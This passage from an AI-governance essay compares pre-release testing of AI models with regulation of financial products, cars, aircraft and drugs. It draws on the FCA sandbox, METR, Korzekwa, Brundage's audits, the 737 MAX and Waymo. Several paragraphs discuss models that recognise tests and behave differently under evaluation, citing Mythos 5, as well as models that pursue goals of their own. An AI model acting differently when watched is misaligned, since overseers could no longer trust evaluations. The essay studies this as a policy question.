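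The FCA accepted only firms with a genuine innovation that would benefit consumers, and investors might have liked such firms anyway. To account for this, Cornelli and colleagues compared early entrants with firms that the FCA accepted later, which had passed the same selection. They also compared entrants with outside firms of similar age, location and industry, whose chief executives were of the same gender. Both methods gave an effect of about 15%.

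Neither method fully removes the problem. A firm may apply to the sandbox just as it is preparing to grow and seek investors, so it would have raised more money then even without the scheme. The researchers found no sign that early entrants were pulling ahead before they joined, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The sandbox seems to have helped investors who could not judge the firms' quality themselves. Its effect was larger for small and young firms, and entrants attracted more first-time and foreign investors. The effect was smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the FCA's advice also mattered. These results are better evidence for the lemons argument than the label studies are, because the investors were spending real money.

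However, most of the extra money arrived in the first two quarters after entry, when many firms were still running their tests. Investors seem to have rewarded firms for being admitted by the FCA rather than for good test results. An AI company might gain from the news that a respected evaluator is working with it, whatever the evaluator later finds. The study measured capital rather than launch dates or customers, so it can't show that products reached the market sooner.

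### Where the comparison with products breaks down

Some AI safety researchers reject comparisons with consumer products. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release works best when the main danger is to the customer, as with cars and toys. A powerful AI model could do damage before release if thieves stole it, employees misused it, or it pursued goals of its own. METR thinks laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are a better comparison, since they need strong security long before anyone sells a product.

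The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face later supported this argument, because it mostly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. METR recommends earlier tests, monitoring of internal use and better protection against theft. These measures would be less likely to delay a launch, because developers could carry them out during training, but they could delay developers' own use of a model. METR says tests before release are probably still necessary.

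In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) adds that test results may not predict how an AI system will behave in use. In one of his examples, a researcher working with simulated organisms tested each mutant separately and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, then reproduced quickly once back in the main simulation.

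Unlike medicines, newer AI models might behave differently because they are being tested, if they try to judge whether they are in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. A developer can spend weeks on a test that does not predict behaviour in use and gain little safety from it. Korzekwa still accepts that rules like those for products may be useful alongside other measures.

AI models also change much faster than medicines. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were released three weeks apart. At that pace, a company would release about 20 models in 14 months, the median approval time for a standard drug in 2001.

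Brundage and colleagues answer two of these objections. Their audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI, so they could find dangers that arise before release. To keep up with new models, auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, only periodically, while software would continuously check things that change quickly, such as the settings of a live system. A release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

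Reviewing only what has changed saves time, but it can be dangerous, as the 737 MAX showed. Boeing presented the aircraft as an update of an older design, and a software change that seemed small turned out to be the most important part. Waymo has a milder version of the same problem. Its service in Denver and San Diego uses only a new minivan with the next generation of its driving system. Waymo's safety record is good evidence about the company but weaker evidence about this vehicle, because the record probably comes mostly from older cars.

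The reply is less convincing on whether tests predict behaviour. Running a test more often doesn't help if the model recognises it each time. Continuous monitoring could catch what the tests missed, but only after the model is in use.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The lesson about reviewers applies most directly to AI, because a shortage of testers can delay a model just as a shortage of reviewers can delay a drug. The possible time saving is smaller, though, because tests of frontier models usually take weeks. More testers could save months only if a long queue had formed. Fees from developers could pay for more testers, and the FDA's experience suggests that the number of testers would affect speed more than who paid them.

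It would probably also help if an agency told developers during training which abilities it would test and what safeguards it would expect, without revealing the test questions. Inexperienced drug companies gained most from the FDA's advice, so this might also reduce the advantage of large AI developers that already know how a review works.

Boeing's case supports giving evaluators access to internal documents and staff, even if this takes longer than testing the finished model. But extra checks must reduce the risk of a halt by more to save time in AI, because the known halts of 2026 lasted weeks, compared with 20 months for Boeing's grounding. To save time on average, an extra week of checks would need to lower the chance of a six-week halt by about 17 percentage points, but the chance of a 20-month grounding by only about 1 point. Developers that think only about speed will therefore have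 less reason than Boeing to accept a deeper review, unless future halts are much longer.

Waymo's method of expanding in stages and counting failures works for harms that are common enough to count. Even good driverless cars have occasional minor crashes, and millions of miles produce enough of them for a reliable comparison. An AI developer could use the same method to decide whether to let a coding agent run for longer or to relax a filter that blocks harmless requests, but could not safely use it to find out how often a model helps someone start an epidemic.
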